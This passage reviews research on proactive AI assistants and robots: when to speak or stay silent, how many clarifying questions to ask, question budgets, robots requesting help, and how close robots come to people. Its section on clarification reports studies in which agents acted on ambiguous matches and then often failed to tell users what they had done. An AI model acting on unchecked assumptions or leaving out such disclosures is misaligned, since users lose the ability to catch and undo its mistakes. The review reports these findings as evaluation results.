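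Adding the graph model raised F1 for all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 points. Little of this gain came from timing, and more came from identifying what to help with. When Liu and colleagues had the language models make a suggestion after every event but kept everything else the same, F1 fell by only 3.2 points. It fell by 8.6 points when they replaced the relevant files and pages with random ones.

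Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the system acted on about 81% of events even with its timing switched on. According to the benchmark's labels, help was required at only about 24% of events, and silence was acceptable at about half.

### Speaking only when a group is stuck

The group-chat agent in *ProACT* needs a stronger reason to speak. It writes a short message only when it finds an unresolved breakdown, such as a forgotten budget limit, a plan with nobody in charge, or an argument that keeps repeating without progress. It picks a set of instructions to suit the kind of problem.

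The benchmark contains 3,244 moments from software discussions, meetings and invented conversations, half of which call for silence. At these moments, GPT-5.4 replied every time without the method and 39.3% of the time with it. The 100% reply rate is weak evidence of GPT-5.4's judgement, because without the method it was only asked to write the next message. It would have been fairer to tell the model that it could stay silent.

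The reported figures imply that the agent with the method spoke at about 72% of the moments that called for a message. These rates look better with an equal mix of the two kinds of moment than they would in an ordinary conversation. If only ten turns in every hundred called for help, the agent would speak at about seven of those and at 35 of the other 90, so five out of six of its messages would come at turns labeled for silence.

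Some of those messages might still be welcome, and some of the labels might be wrong. Language models supplied most of the labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the doubtful cases. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, then judged the results and rated about two-thirds of the plain model's replies at moments labelled "silent" as appropriate. This suggests that either the labels were too strict or the judge was too lenient. It's hard to know which without asking the people who took part in the conversations.

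### Forecasting what happens if nobody helps

In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) built a shop assistant that compares the likely results of each choice before it acts. From a few video frames, it describes what a customer is doing and probably wants. It then forecasts the benefit and risk of greeting the customer, asking about their needs, giving information, recommending a product or holding back. If someone is comparing two labels, an early recommendation might feel pushy, while holding back would let them continue but leave a question unanswered.

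The assistant chose the preferred action in 63.7% of 509 test cases when it had all five forecasts, and in 45.4% when it had none. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the forecast for holding back, the assistant lost most of that gain and fell to 47.9%, even though it could still choose to hold back.

This fits the decision theory, in which an agent must estimate the value of silence to judge an offer. But the model may simply choose badly whenever any forecast is missing, because it normally sees one for every option. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by removing a different forecast. The test cases were also synthetic, with preferred actions that came from sales rules and expert review, so the results don't show whether real customers would be better off. Forecasting helped this assistant but did not make it the best one available. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older general-purpose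 models, scored 69.0% and 69.7% without the special training.

### Whether newer models do better

Several of these comparisons use old models. Fu and colleagues compared PRISM with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the shop assistant's strongest competitors were also out of date by the time the paper appeared. Liu and colleagues give results for newer models on ProactiveBench, without the graph model and with the judge from 2024. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that they report:

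| | Unwanted share of offers | Needed moments caught | Moments when silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 98.1% | about 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 97.7% | about 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1% | 71.2% | about 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.3% | 85.9% | about 39% |

The newer models hold back more often, but not always at the right moments. Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer unwanted offers than GPT-4o but missed more chances to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was silent about as often as Opus, yet half of its offers were unwanted. GPT-5.4 made fewer unwanted offers than GPT-4o and missed hardly any more chances to help.

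Whether Opus or GPT-5.4 is the better assistant depends on how much a person minds each kind of error. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a paper on a wearable assistant that listens to conversations, reports how well its agent performs at different permitted levels of false alarms. A designer can then choose the level that suits the setting. This is more useful than a single F1 score, which doesn't show this trade-off.

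In live video, recent models often make the opposite error and stay silent when they should speak. *Omni-Life* (2026) tested assistants on video of people's daily lives. Gemini 3.8 Live answered 78% of direct questions correctly but caught only 3.4% of the moments when it should have spoken unprompted. JoyAI caught the most, 20%, but its F1 score of 1.7% implies that only about one in a hundred of its remarks was well placed. The best of the 12 set-ups handled 4.5% of the videos entirely correctly.

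Models can also intervene late. In *ProactEgoMem* (2026), which uses video from wearable cameras, 67% to 93% of interventions began late, depending on the model family. Most delays were only a few seconds, which matters little for a shopping reminder but a good deal for a pan that is about to catch fire. The weakness was in noticing events, since the models usually explained correctly the ones they noticed.

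Training a model to be less talkative can make it worse at judging when to stay silent. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) found that models trained specially for proactive use made fewer redundant remarks but also stayed silent when they should have spoken. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the training gave unequal weight to examples of silence and speech.

The difference between chat and video probably comes from what the assistant has to do. In PITCH, the model already has a good message and only has to wait, but it tends to send the message too soon. In the video tests, it first has to notice that something has happened. An assistant with news about the late guests is therefore more likely to interrupt the cook too early, while one watching the sauce is more likely to warn the cook too late or not at all. None of these papers tests the strongest models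 on sale in December 2026, so they don't show whether either problem remains in those models.

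## How many questions should an agent ask?

An agent that isn't sure what a person wants can ask. The answer may prevent a wrong guess, but the question interrupts the person. Some designers limit the number of questions and accept the mistakes that follow, while others let the agent ask as many questions as it needs to keep mistakes within a limit.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with an answer than without it. Suppose the kitchen robot is deciding whether to empty the bowl of cloudy water and estimates a 10% chance that the cook is saving it. Emptying the bowl gains 2 points if the water is waste and loses 20 if the cook is saving it. Leaving it alone scores 0.

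- **Without asking,** emptying the bowl is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, so the robot should leave it, for a score of 0.
- **After asking,** the robot empties the bowl only if the water is waste, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The answer is therefore worth 1.8 points. If a question costs the cook 1 point of attention, the robot should ask.

The robot might also estimate a 10% chance that the cook wants the peelings for stock. Throwing them away by mistake loses only 5 points, so clearing them at once is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. An answer would raise this to 1.8, a gain of 0.5, which is less than the robot loses by asking. The robot is equally unsure about the water and the peelings, but should ask only about the water. Asking whether the water is for the sauce or for soup has no value, because the robot would leave the bowl alone either way.

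People seem to reason somewhat like this. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 118 people imagine requests such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets or breaking down one of several doors with a sledgehammer. Uncertainty about the request raised their rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points out of 100, while the risk of a more serious mistake raised it by only about 4.5.

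*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models do this calculation from their own estimates of what the user might mean and how the user would answer. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

But the method depends on the model's estimates. In one set of guessing games, at the highest penalty per question, an agent that never asked scored 0 and the value-of-information agent scored −0.96. An agent with accurate estimates should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated the value of the answers.

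### Putting a price on a question

An interruption budget is simpler. It caps the number of optional questions an agent may put to a person during a task. In the most detailed test of such budgets, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, also scored the effort that each question demands, because a count treats a useful question and a pointless one alike. Their user-attention cost adds up the following for every optional question:

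cost = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

A language model rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. A question has high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. A question rated 15 for readability and 8 for value gets a penalty of 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45. One rated 8 and 2 gets 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, so one confusing, avoidable question can add nearly as much penalty as two good ones.

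The researchers checked the score against human opinion by having two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of a pair. Leaving out ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher score as the more tiring one 75% of the time. The value rating alone matched their choice 74% of the time, and the readability rating 57%, which could be chance. Pointless questions therefore seem to tire people more than awkward wording does. But the annotators were reading transcripts, not answering the questions, and the researchers had chosen pairs whose scores differed by at least half a unit.

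### What a budget saves and loses

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models in four customer-service domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model, GPT-5.5, played the customers. Each customer began with a vague request and revealed preferences only when asked. One shopper said "Find me milks & creams" but didn't at first mention the dietary needs, package size or price limit.

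With no limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation. The table shows what happened when the number of questions was limited. Some of its figures are calculated from the reported averages.

| Optional questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward (out of 100) | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
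| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

An agent that never asked anything would have kept 72% of the reward, so keeping 86% to 94% is a modest improvement. The last column is a fairer measure. With one question, the agents missed half of the extra reward they could have gained by asking.

Later questions were less useful than earlier ones. Those beyond a three-question limit added 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for unlimited asking. Someone who values a unit of attention at two points of reward is therefore slightly better off with the limit. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%.

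The cap counts messages, and more than half of them contained several questions, so agents limited to one message still asked about 1.7 questions per conversation. This may explain why a one-message cap preserved 93% of the gain from asking in online shopping, where a shopper can list several requirements in one reply, but only 20% in the airline domain.

Budgets also did less well outside customer service. In a test on research questions, where the user held back up to 20 clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 16% but lowered reward by 3.1 points. The researchers valued a unit of attention at three points of reward, and by that measure unlimited asking did better.

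### Choosing which questions to ask

A budget doesn't help an agent pick its questions, so Zhang and colleagues added memory-guided review. Before the agent asks a question, the same model checks it against a record of the user's earlier answers and a summary of what the agent has found. The model then sends, rewrites or drops the question.

At the same budget, this review cut attention cost by a further 13% and lowered reward by less than a point. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the memory, review lowered reward and the value of the questions at equal attention cost, presumably because the reviewing model had no record of what the user had already said.

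Even with memory, the review blocked useful questions in online shopping. The model treated options on a product page as the shopper's choices, though a list of available waist sizes doesn't show which one the shopper wears. When the researchers required a specific reason for every block, reward rose by 5.2 points on three GPT models. Two Llama models gained less than two points each, which could be chance. The researchers didn't extend this rule to the other domains because it seemed to lower reward in retail during development. Even when agents could ask without limit, they drew out only 31% of the shoppers' requirements, so their main fault in online shopping was failing to ask about things they should have.

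An adapted value-of-information test did worse than the budget. Attention cost was slightly higher than with unlimited asking (30.7 compared with 29.5 on a 100-point scale), and reward was two points lower. This is weak evidence against the principle, because the adapted test measured how much an answer would increase the agent's certainty about what the user meant, not how much it would improve the result. In the kitchen example, it would have treated the water and the peelings alike. It also allowed some questions after rejecting them twice.

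The researchers later fixed that leak and gave three GPT models both the test and a budget. The models asked questions about as often as they did with the budget alone, but they chose less valuable ones and earned 4.6 fewer points at equal cost. An agent that poorly estimates the value of an answer may therefore do better with a budget alone.

### Why the best number depends on the model

When they could ask freely, GPT-6-Astra gained 7.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost and Grok-4.6 gained 7.3. No other model gained more than 3.3. Asking more questions did not always bring a larger gain. In the telecoms domain, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. GPT-6-Astra also sent about 12 other messages per conversation, which customers had to read but the study did not count toward attention cost.

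At three points of reward per unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A designer should therefore allow more questions to a model that asks well, even though a model that asks badly may seem to need more help.

Results also depend on how the customer behaves. With a one-question budget, memory-guided review raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when simulated customers gave only the details it asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which simulated customers are closer to real ones, and neither set gets tired or leaves the conversation.

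### Robots that ask when they are uncertain

Robotics researchers have mostly started by setting a limit on mistakes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists possible next steps as multiple-choice options and scores each one. KnowNo discards the options that score below a cut-off. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

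The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collect a few hundred situations with known right answers and record the score the model gave the right option in each. For an 85% success rate, they set the cut-off so that at least 85% of those scores are above it, with a small margin for chance. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model scores the plastic bowl at 0.55 and the metal one at 0.35, the robot keeps both options and asks.

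The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. In kitchen tasks with an 85% target, it needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the collected ones, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

KnowNo asked for help 10% to 24% less than simpler methods, but it still asked often. When a robot arm used it to sort three pieces of toy food by a person's preferences, the arm succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. KnowNo's cut-off for asking is also the same whatever the stakes, so the robot is as cautious about choosing a snack as about putting metal in a microwave.

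Later methods try to ask for the right kind of help. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) predicts the results of ten possible movements. It acts if one result clearly fits the request, asks a question if several might, and requests a physical correction if none does. In a cup-moving task, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's time steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit. But the researchers counted a spoken question as a single step, so these figures reflect physical effort more than interruption.

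Yuan and colleagues also found that having the model reason step by step before scoring the options could make it ask for clarification nearly every time. It asked fewer needless questions when it first listed what the person might have meant and estimated how likely each meaning was.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how often a robot may fail the whole task. On practice tasks, they try many cut-offs for requesting help, keep those that pass a statistical test for staying within that limit, and choose the one that leads to the fewest requests. In simulation, three robot models requested help at 21%, 33% and 49% of steps, and their success rates rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

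The model that asked most succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 65.5% when it asked equally often at random moments and 62.8% with no help. Most of the gain therefore came from asking at the right moments. The robot also needed less help in later rounds as it stored corrections. But the helper was another computer program, and a human cook probably wouldn't answer questions as often as the model asked them, which was at every second step.

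Conformal prediction may not suit every robot either. *INSIGHT* (2025), which covers models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, reports better results from training a separate model to recognise when the robot needs help.

### Questions that a cap should not block

A robot with a limit on mistakes may ask more questions than a person will answer, while a limit on questions may block the one that would have prevented a serious error. In the budget study, an agent that had used up its questions was told to proceed with reasonable defaults and its best judgement. That may be fine for choosing the colour of a shirt, but a robot following the same instruction might pour away the cook's water.

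Zhang and colleagues exempt exchanges that a company's policy requires, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations, from the question budget. If the agent adds an optional question to such a message, the message counts. Conversations averaged about 3.7 exempt messages, more than the number of optional ones even when the agent could ask without limit. If each exempt message is counted as one unit, the savings with budgets of one, two and three questions fall from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%. An exemption can be sensible, but the evaluation should still count the exempt messages.

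This exemption works only if somebody has written a policy, and most households don't have one. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that a policy define high-impact actions by the tool involved, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from the wording of a request. The agent should then name the exact action when it asks for approval. A household could require the robot to ask before emptying any container into the sink, but not before moving one.

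Stakes alone may be a poor guide to which actions an agent should confirm with the user. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, the students' wish to confirm an action seemed to depend more on whether it was irreversible or visible to others than on its stakes. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which feature mattered.

An exemption also fails if the agent doesn't realise that it should ask. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a stricter standard. Before acting, an agent must check every assumption behind the action or have the user settle it. Otherwise, it must tell the user about the assumption while the action can still be undone.

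In one test, agents received requests such as cancelling a named person's reservation when two reservations matched. When the search showed one reservation and a count of two, 36 older agents went ahead in 54% of runs. When it showed both reservations, they went ahead in 20%. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead in either case. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, these newer models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. Allowing them unlimited questions would not have helped, because they had no reason to ask.

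Better tools can prevent some of these errors. In a retail test, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first. When the lookup returned the added customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, agents had to ask one easy question, but task completion stayed close to its level without the added customer.

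*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes limiting the agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer. The *AgentAbstain* (2026) benchmark similarly gives credit to an agent that completes the safe parts of a task and declines the dangerous part. An agent that has used up its question budget could also limit itself to safe, reversible actions. The robot could move the bowl aside without emptying it, or turn down the heat under a sauce that is starting to burn.

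The agent must also tell the person what it has done. Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 older agents. Twelve acted despite the second match, and 11 of those mentioned it in at most half of the runs where they acted. A cook who doesn't know the robot has turned down the heat can't turn it back up in time for dinner.

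## How close should a robot come to a person?

A home robot can disturb someone just by coming too close, even if it says nothing. In many experiments, adults were content with a robot half a metre to a metre away, but average distances range from about 30 cm to more than 1.7 m. The distance depends a lot on what the robot is doing, how it looks, how fast it moves and which side it comes from.

### Hall's four zones

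Proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, began with the American anthropologist Edward Hall. In the 1960s, Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Close Encounters*, give these figures for northern Europeans:

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Partners and close friends |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Conversation between friends |
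| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Conversation with people who are not friends |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | Speeches |

The borders are approximate. According to Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey (2014) in *‘Hey robot, please step back!’*, Hall estimated distances by eye, in arm lengths, and expected them to vary between cultures.

People would keep a robot at least 1.2 m away if they treated it as a stranger, but they might not care how close it came if they treated it as furniture. A distance of half a metre is harder to interpret. Stratton and colleagues found that people kept an average of 51 cm from one another, but also stopped about 55 cm from a headless tailor's dummy. *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann, 2020) uses the 51 cm figure for comparison.

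### Telling a robot when to stop

Most of the evidence comes from stop-distance experiments, which psychologists first used to study the distances people keep from each other. A robot starts a few metres away and drives towards a person, who says "stop" or presses a button when it is close enough. The researcher then measures the gap. In a common variant, the person walks up to a stationary robot instead.

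Walters and colleagues tested 28 adults in a conference room furnished as a living room, using a PeopleBot, a roughly human-sized robot on wheels with a simple arm. About 40% of the adults let it come to 50 cm, where its safety system stopped it, so some of them might have let it come closer. About 10% wanted it to stay more than 1.2 m away. The researchers estimated the distances from video to the nearest 25 cm.

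They suggest that the 40% did not see the robot as a social being, since few people would let a stranger come so close. This is plausible, but the tailor's dummy shows that distance alone isn't enough to tell how people saw the robot.

In a study from the same paper, 131 children stood an average of 1.73 m from a PeopleBot robot, well inside Hall's social zone. The children came in groups, took cues from one another and chose where to stand before the robot had moved. They may also have stood where they had a good view, so the result doesn't show that children need more space than adults.

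### The robot's task and its looks

In *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007), 33 adults pressed a button when a robot was close enough, and its laser sensor measured the distance. They let it come to 49 cm on average when it brought a tray of cups for them to examine. They stopped it at 61 cm when they were going to give it spoken commands, and at 60 cm when it was only driving past.

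So the cook might let the robot come closer when it is bringing a spoon than when it is crossing the room. But a shorter distance doesn't always mean greater comfort. By the fifth week, returning participants chose the spoken commands as the most comfortable task more often than the tray, at least when the robot ignored the button and kept approaching. They probably let it come close with the tray because they had to reach the cups.

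The participants also kept a robot with a head and humanlike arms roughly 10 cm farther away than a more mechanical one. The robot's height had no clear effect. They let the robot come 3 cm closer when it approached diagonally from the front than from straight ahead, a difference too small to matter much in a kitchen.

Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked in *Sharing Spaces with Robots in a Home Scenario* whether the humanlike robot stayed farther away because people saw it as more human. People did rate it as more humanlike, but the link between those ratings and distance was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. The robot's arms and head might have affected the distance for other reasons, such as making it look bulkier.

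### Getting used to a robot

Twelve of the 33 adults came back for a total of eight sessions over five weeks. They watched television while the robot served them, played a game with it and talked while it drove through the room. Their preferred distance averaged 56.5 cm in the first week, 57 cm in the second and 51.4 cm in the fifth. The drop was not quite statistically significant. The effects of appearance and direction also faded, although only three of the returning adults used each version of the robot.

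A later six-week study by the same group found an earlier change. Distances fell during the first one or two sessions and then stayed about the same, according to the summary in *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (Krenn, Gross and colleagues, 2021). Only seven people took part, most of them retired, and two left because the repeated measurements bored them. Participants seemed to keep slightly farther away in sessions when the robot malfunctioned, so familiarity may not always bring people closer.

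In these studies, people wanted more space when they first met a robot than they did later, but the findings differ on how long this lasted. A household could reasonably start with a larger distance and reduce it after a week or two if nobody minds.

### How far to trust an average

Walters later calculated an average of 57 cm across the group's experiments. Lauckner and colleagues object that those experiments differed too much in their measurements, participants and settings to combine. They also point to a study by Hüttenrauch and colleagues with the same model of robot, in which only about 10% of participants operated within the intimate zone. In contrast, 40% of Walters's adults went to 50 cm or closer. The cut-offs differ by 5 cm and the tasks also differed, but the gap between 10% and 40% is large for experiments with one type of robot.

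Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) statistically combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* Some of the original papers didn't report all the numbers needed, so they had to request some data by email and estimate other values from the papers' text and figures. These gaps in reporting make the combined average less reliable.

Several papers can also report the same experiment. *A personalized robot companion?*, by Syrdal, Koay and colleagues, relates distance to personality among 33 people who met a robot in the same three situations that Koay and colleagues used. The paper on humanlike appearance also has 33 participants and the same three situations. All three papers probably describe the same people, and if so, their agreement is not replication.

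An average also leaves out stable differences between people. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, the same person's distance typically varied by about 5 cm across three sessions, while distances varied by about 11 cm between people. A robot would do better to learn each person's preference than to rely on a more precise average.

### Gaze, size and voice

In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) tested 30 people with the PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms. Average distances ranged from 25 to 52 cm across conditions, mostly within or near Hall's intimate zone. People with experience of robots or pets kept a smaller distance. When the robot's head pointed at a person's face instead of their legs, women kept farther away and men came closer. Because the study had only 30 people, this difference between women and men needs to be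 replicated before anyone designs a robot around it.

The psychologist Michael Argyle's equilibrium theory may explain such effects. Eye contact and closeness both make an encounter more intimate, so people who get too much of one reduce the other. Mumm and Mutlu (2011), in *Human-robot proxemics*, tested this with a humanoid robot, Wakamaru, which they made either likeable or unlikeable. People who disliked it stood farther away when it looked at them more, while those who liked it kept the same distance. A robot that has just annoyed someone might therefore do well to turn its head away as well as move back.

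People don't seem to give small robots a proportionally small space. Lehmann and colleagues put a 58 cm humanoid called NAO on a platform, with its head a little below each person's height. The 40 participants stopped 48 cm away on average, though a personal zone scaled to the robot's size would have run from 16 to 42 cm. But they had stopped to read instructions on the robot's chest, so a comfortable reading distance could explain the result by itself.

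The posture of the robot and the person may matter more. Lehmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Obaid and colleagues in which people approached a NAO robot on the floor. They stopped about 50 cm away when it was standing and 35 cm away when it was sitting. When the robot approached them, standing people kept it about 10 cm farther away than seated people did.

Outside the laboratory, people often come closer to robots than Hall's zones predict. *Come Closer* (Moujahid, Robb and colleagues, 2023) describes 120 encounters recorded by a stationary robot receptionist in the lobby of a Scottish robotics centre. Visitors who spoke to the robot came within 0.88 m on average, although Hall's zone for conversation with strangers begins at 1.2 m. Visitors who ignored it kept about 1.8 m away.

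The researchers also gave the robot two personalities. People who spoke to the "introvert" came within 0.61 m, compared with 1.19 m for the "extrovert". Moujahid and colleagues take this as a sign that people were more comfortable with the introvert. But the introvert spoke more quietly, so people may have moved closer to hear it. Anyone checking in also had to use a kiosk beside the robot, so the distances are limited evidence of preference.

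At an arts festival, Krenn and colleagues told visitors to stay at least an arm's length from an industrial robot arm. Most came much closer, some putting their faces or hands near its camera to see how it would react. People sometimes choose a distance that is comfortable but unsafe, so a robot needs a safety limit that doesn't depend on what people seem to like.

### Speed and what the robot is carrying

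Lauckner and colleagues had 35 adults drive a hospital transport robot towards themselves along a mock corridor and stop it just before they felt uncomfortable. On average, they wanted at least 77 cm between themselves and the robot when it was in front of them, but 46 cm was enough when it passed to one side. A robot that is about to pass someone can therefore go closer than one heading straight for them, if the person can tell which it is doing.

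The robot travelled at 0.6 or 0.8 m per second, slower than most people walk. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Neggers and colleagues that tested a wider range of speeds. When a robot passed 60 cm away, people were most comfortable at the slowest speed, 0.35 m per second. At 80 cm or more, they preferred 0.8 m per second, because the slowest robot kept them waiting. In virtual reality, Klüber and Onnasch similarly found that people let slower robots come closer.

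Oechsner and colleagues ran their own experiment in a laboratory with a working kitchen, where a robot arm on an overhead rail brought 48 people objects such as a sponge, a plate and a chef's knife. Participants used sliders to set the arm's speed and stopping distance, watched it approach, and adjusted the settings until they were satisfied. Both settings changed roughly linearly with how dangerous other people had rated the object. A kitchen robot should therefore approach differently with a knife than with a sponge.

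This method can find preferences that lie between the few fixed distances most researchers test. But the participants knew when the arm would move and where it would stop, because they had just set it, so the cook might want more room when a robot carrying a knife approaches without warning.

### Small rooms and a busy mind

A person who is concentrating might want a robot to keep farther away. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues tested this with 72 people and a mobile factory robot in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* (2022). They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data. Each person stopped the approaching robot in spaces of three sizes, with and without a memory task.

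Neither room size nor memory load had a significant direct effect on distance, but both had an indirect effect. People felt more tense and less in control in smaller rooms and during the memory task, and those feelings were associated with larger distances. Leichtmann and colleagues conclude that robots should keep farther from people in stressful surroundings.

That advice is sensible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers controlled the room and the task, but not how tense people felt, so the link between tension and distance is a correlation. The result suggests that mental effort makes a robot's approach feel worse, but it doesn't mean that a busy person wants, say, an extra 20 cm. When a cook is pouring hot caramel, waiting to approach may help more than stopping a little farther away.

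### Why a circle is a poor model

The simplest rule for a robot is to stay outside a circle around each person. Researchers in Eindhoven tested that idea in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (2021). They had robots drive past standing people on all four sides, at three distances and in both directions. Twenty people rated a humanoid called Pepper, and another 21 rated a box-shaped warehouse vehicle. After each of 24 passes, they gave a comfort score from 1 to 7:

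| Average comfort | In front | Left | Right | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 5.47 | 4.69 | 4.94 | 4.19 |
| Warehouse vehicle | 5.36 | 4.97 | 5.05 | 4.87 |

People most disliked having a robot pass behind them, especially the humanoid. Some said they could hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate but couldn't see where it was going. Passing on the left or the right made little difference for either robot.

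The researchers measured distance from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. People are thinner from front to back than from shoulder to shoulder, so at the same measured distance, a robot passing behind them left a wider gap than one passing beside them. People were still less comfortable when the robot passed behind them.

The area a robot should avoid depends on how much comfort it is supposed to preserve. The researchers' map of the space around a person was nearly round for a low level of comfort, but stretched out behind the person for a high level.

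This may not hold for someone who is busy, since the participants only had to stand still and judge the robot. A cook bent over a pan might not notice a quiet robot behind them, while one that suddenly appeared in front could startle them. The cook might also step back from the stove without looking, so a robot behind them is dangerous even if they haven't noticed it.

### Comfort in the eyes

People can't keep pressing a button while they cook, so researchers are looking for signs of discomfort that a robot could detect by itself. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, had 19 people aged 22 to 35 chat with Ameca, a humanoid robot 1.87 m tall with silicone skin. The participants sat on a high chair and wore glasses that tracked their eyes. They talked to the robot for three minutes at each of four distances and rated their comfort out of 10:

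| Distance | 2 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort | 8.32 | 7.71 | 7.74 | 7.64 |

Comfort hardly changed between 1.5 m and 0.5 m, even though the robot was large and humanlike. The overall effect of distance was statistically significant, but no pair of distances differed reliably. Everyone also began at 2 m and moved closer, so the conversation at 2 m may have scored highest because it came first.

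Kushina and colleagues then trained several programs to use the eye data to tell comfortable conversations from uncomfortable ones. The best was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. It relied most on how small the pupil became, and reached an F1 score of 0.73 on people whose data was not used in training.

The decision tree was right 67% of the time, only slightly more often than a program that always gave the most common label. The reported scores imply that 49 of the 76 conversations had that label, so such a program would have been right 64% of the time, with an F1 of 0.78. An earlier study of conversations between people reported a better F1 of 0.87, but had only ten participants.

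Pupils also respond to light and mental effort. Kushina and colleagues kept the lighting constant, but the light in a kitchen changes whenever someone opens the fridge. A cook's pupils might change because the robot is too close or because the recipe is difficult. For now, a robot should treat a person's pupils as a weak clue at most, and give more weight to the person stepping away or telling it to move.

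### From comfort to a path

Navigation software typically divides the floor into small squares, gives each one a penalty, and looks for the path with the lowest total. To account for people's comfort, a designer adds a penalty to the squares around each person, highest near the body and falling with distance.

The Eindhoven researchers described comfort with this curve:

comfort = 1 + a × (1 − exp(−d² / 2s²))

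Here d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the person when they are closest. The number a sets how far comfort can rise above its minimum of 1, and s sets how much distance that rise takes. The remaining discomfort is a × exp(−d² / 2s²), which a planner can use as a penalty.

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying plates to the table while the cook stands at the counter. Let a be 5 and s be 40 cm in front of the cook and 50 cm behind, where discomfort reaches farther. A path gets 1 penalty point for each metre of travel and 1 for each point of discomfort. These values are only for illustration, and for simplicity the discomfort counts once, at the robot's closest point to the cook.

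| Route | Length | Closest distance | Discomfort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in front of the cook | 3 m | 50 cm | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Long, in front of the cook | 4.5 m | 90 cm | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Long, behind the cook | 4.5 m | 90 cm | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The robot should take the long route in front. If that route is blocked, it should take the short one, because the detour behind the cook is worse overall even though it leaves more space. If the designer counts each point of discomfort as half a point, the short route is best because it has the lowest total, 4.1 against 4.7 for the long route in front.

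The comparison should also include waiting. If the cook is about to move away and each second of delay adds a penalty of 0.1 points, the robot could wait ten seconds and then take the short route, for a total penalty of 4 points. In a narrow kitchen with no detour, waiting may be the only way to avoid passing close to the cook.

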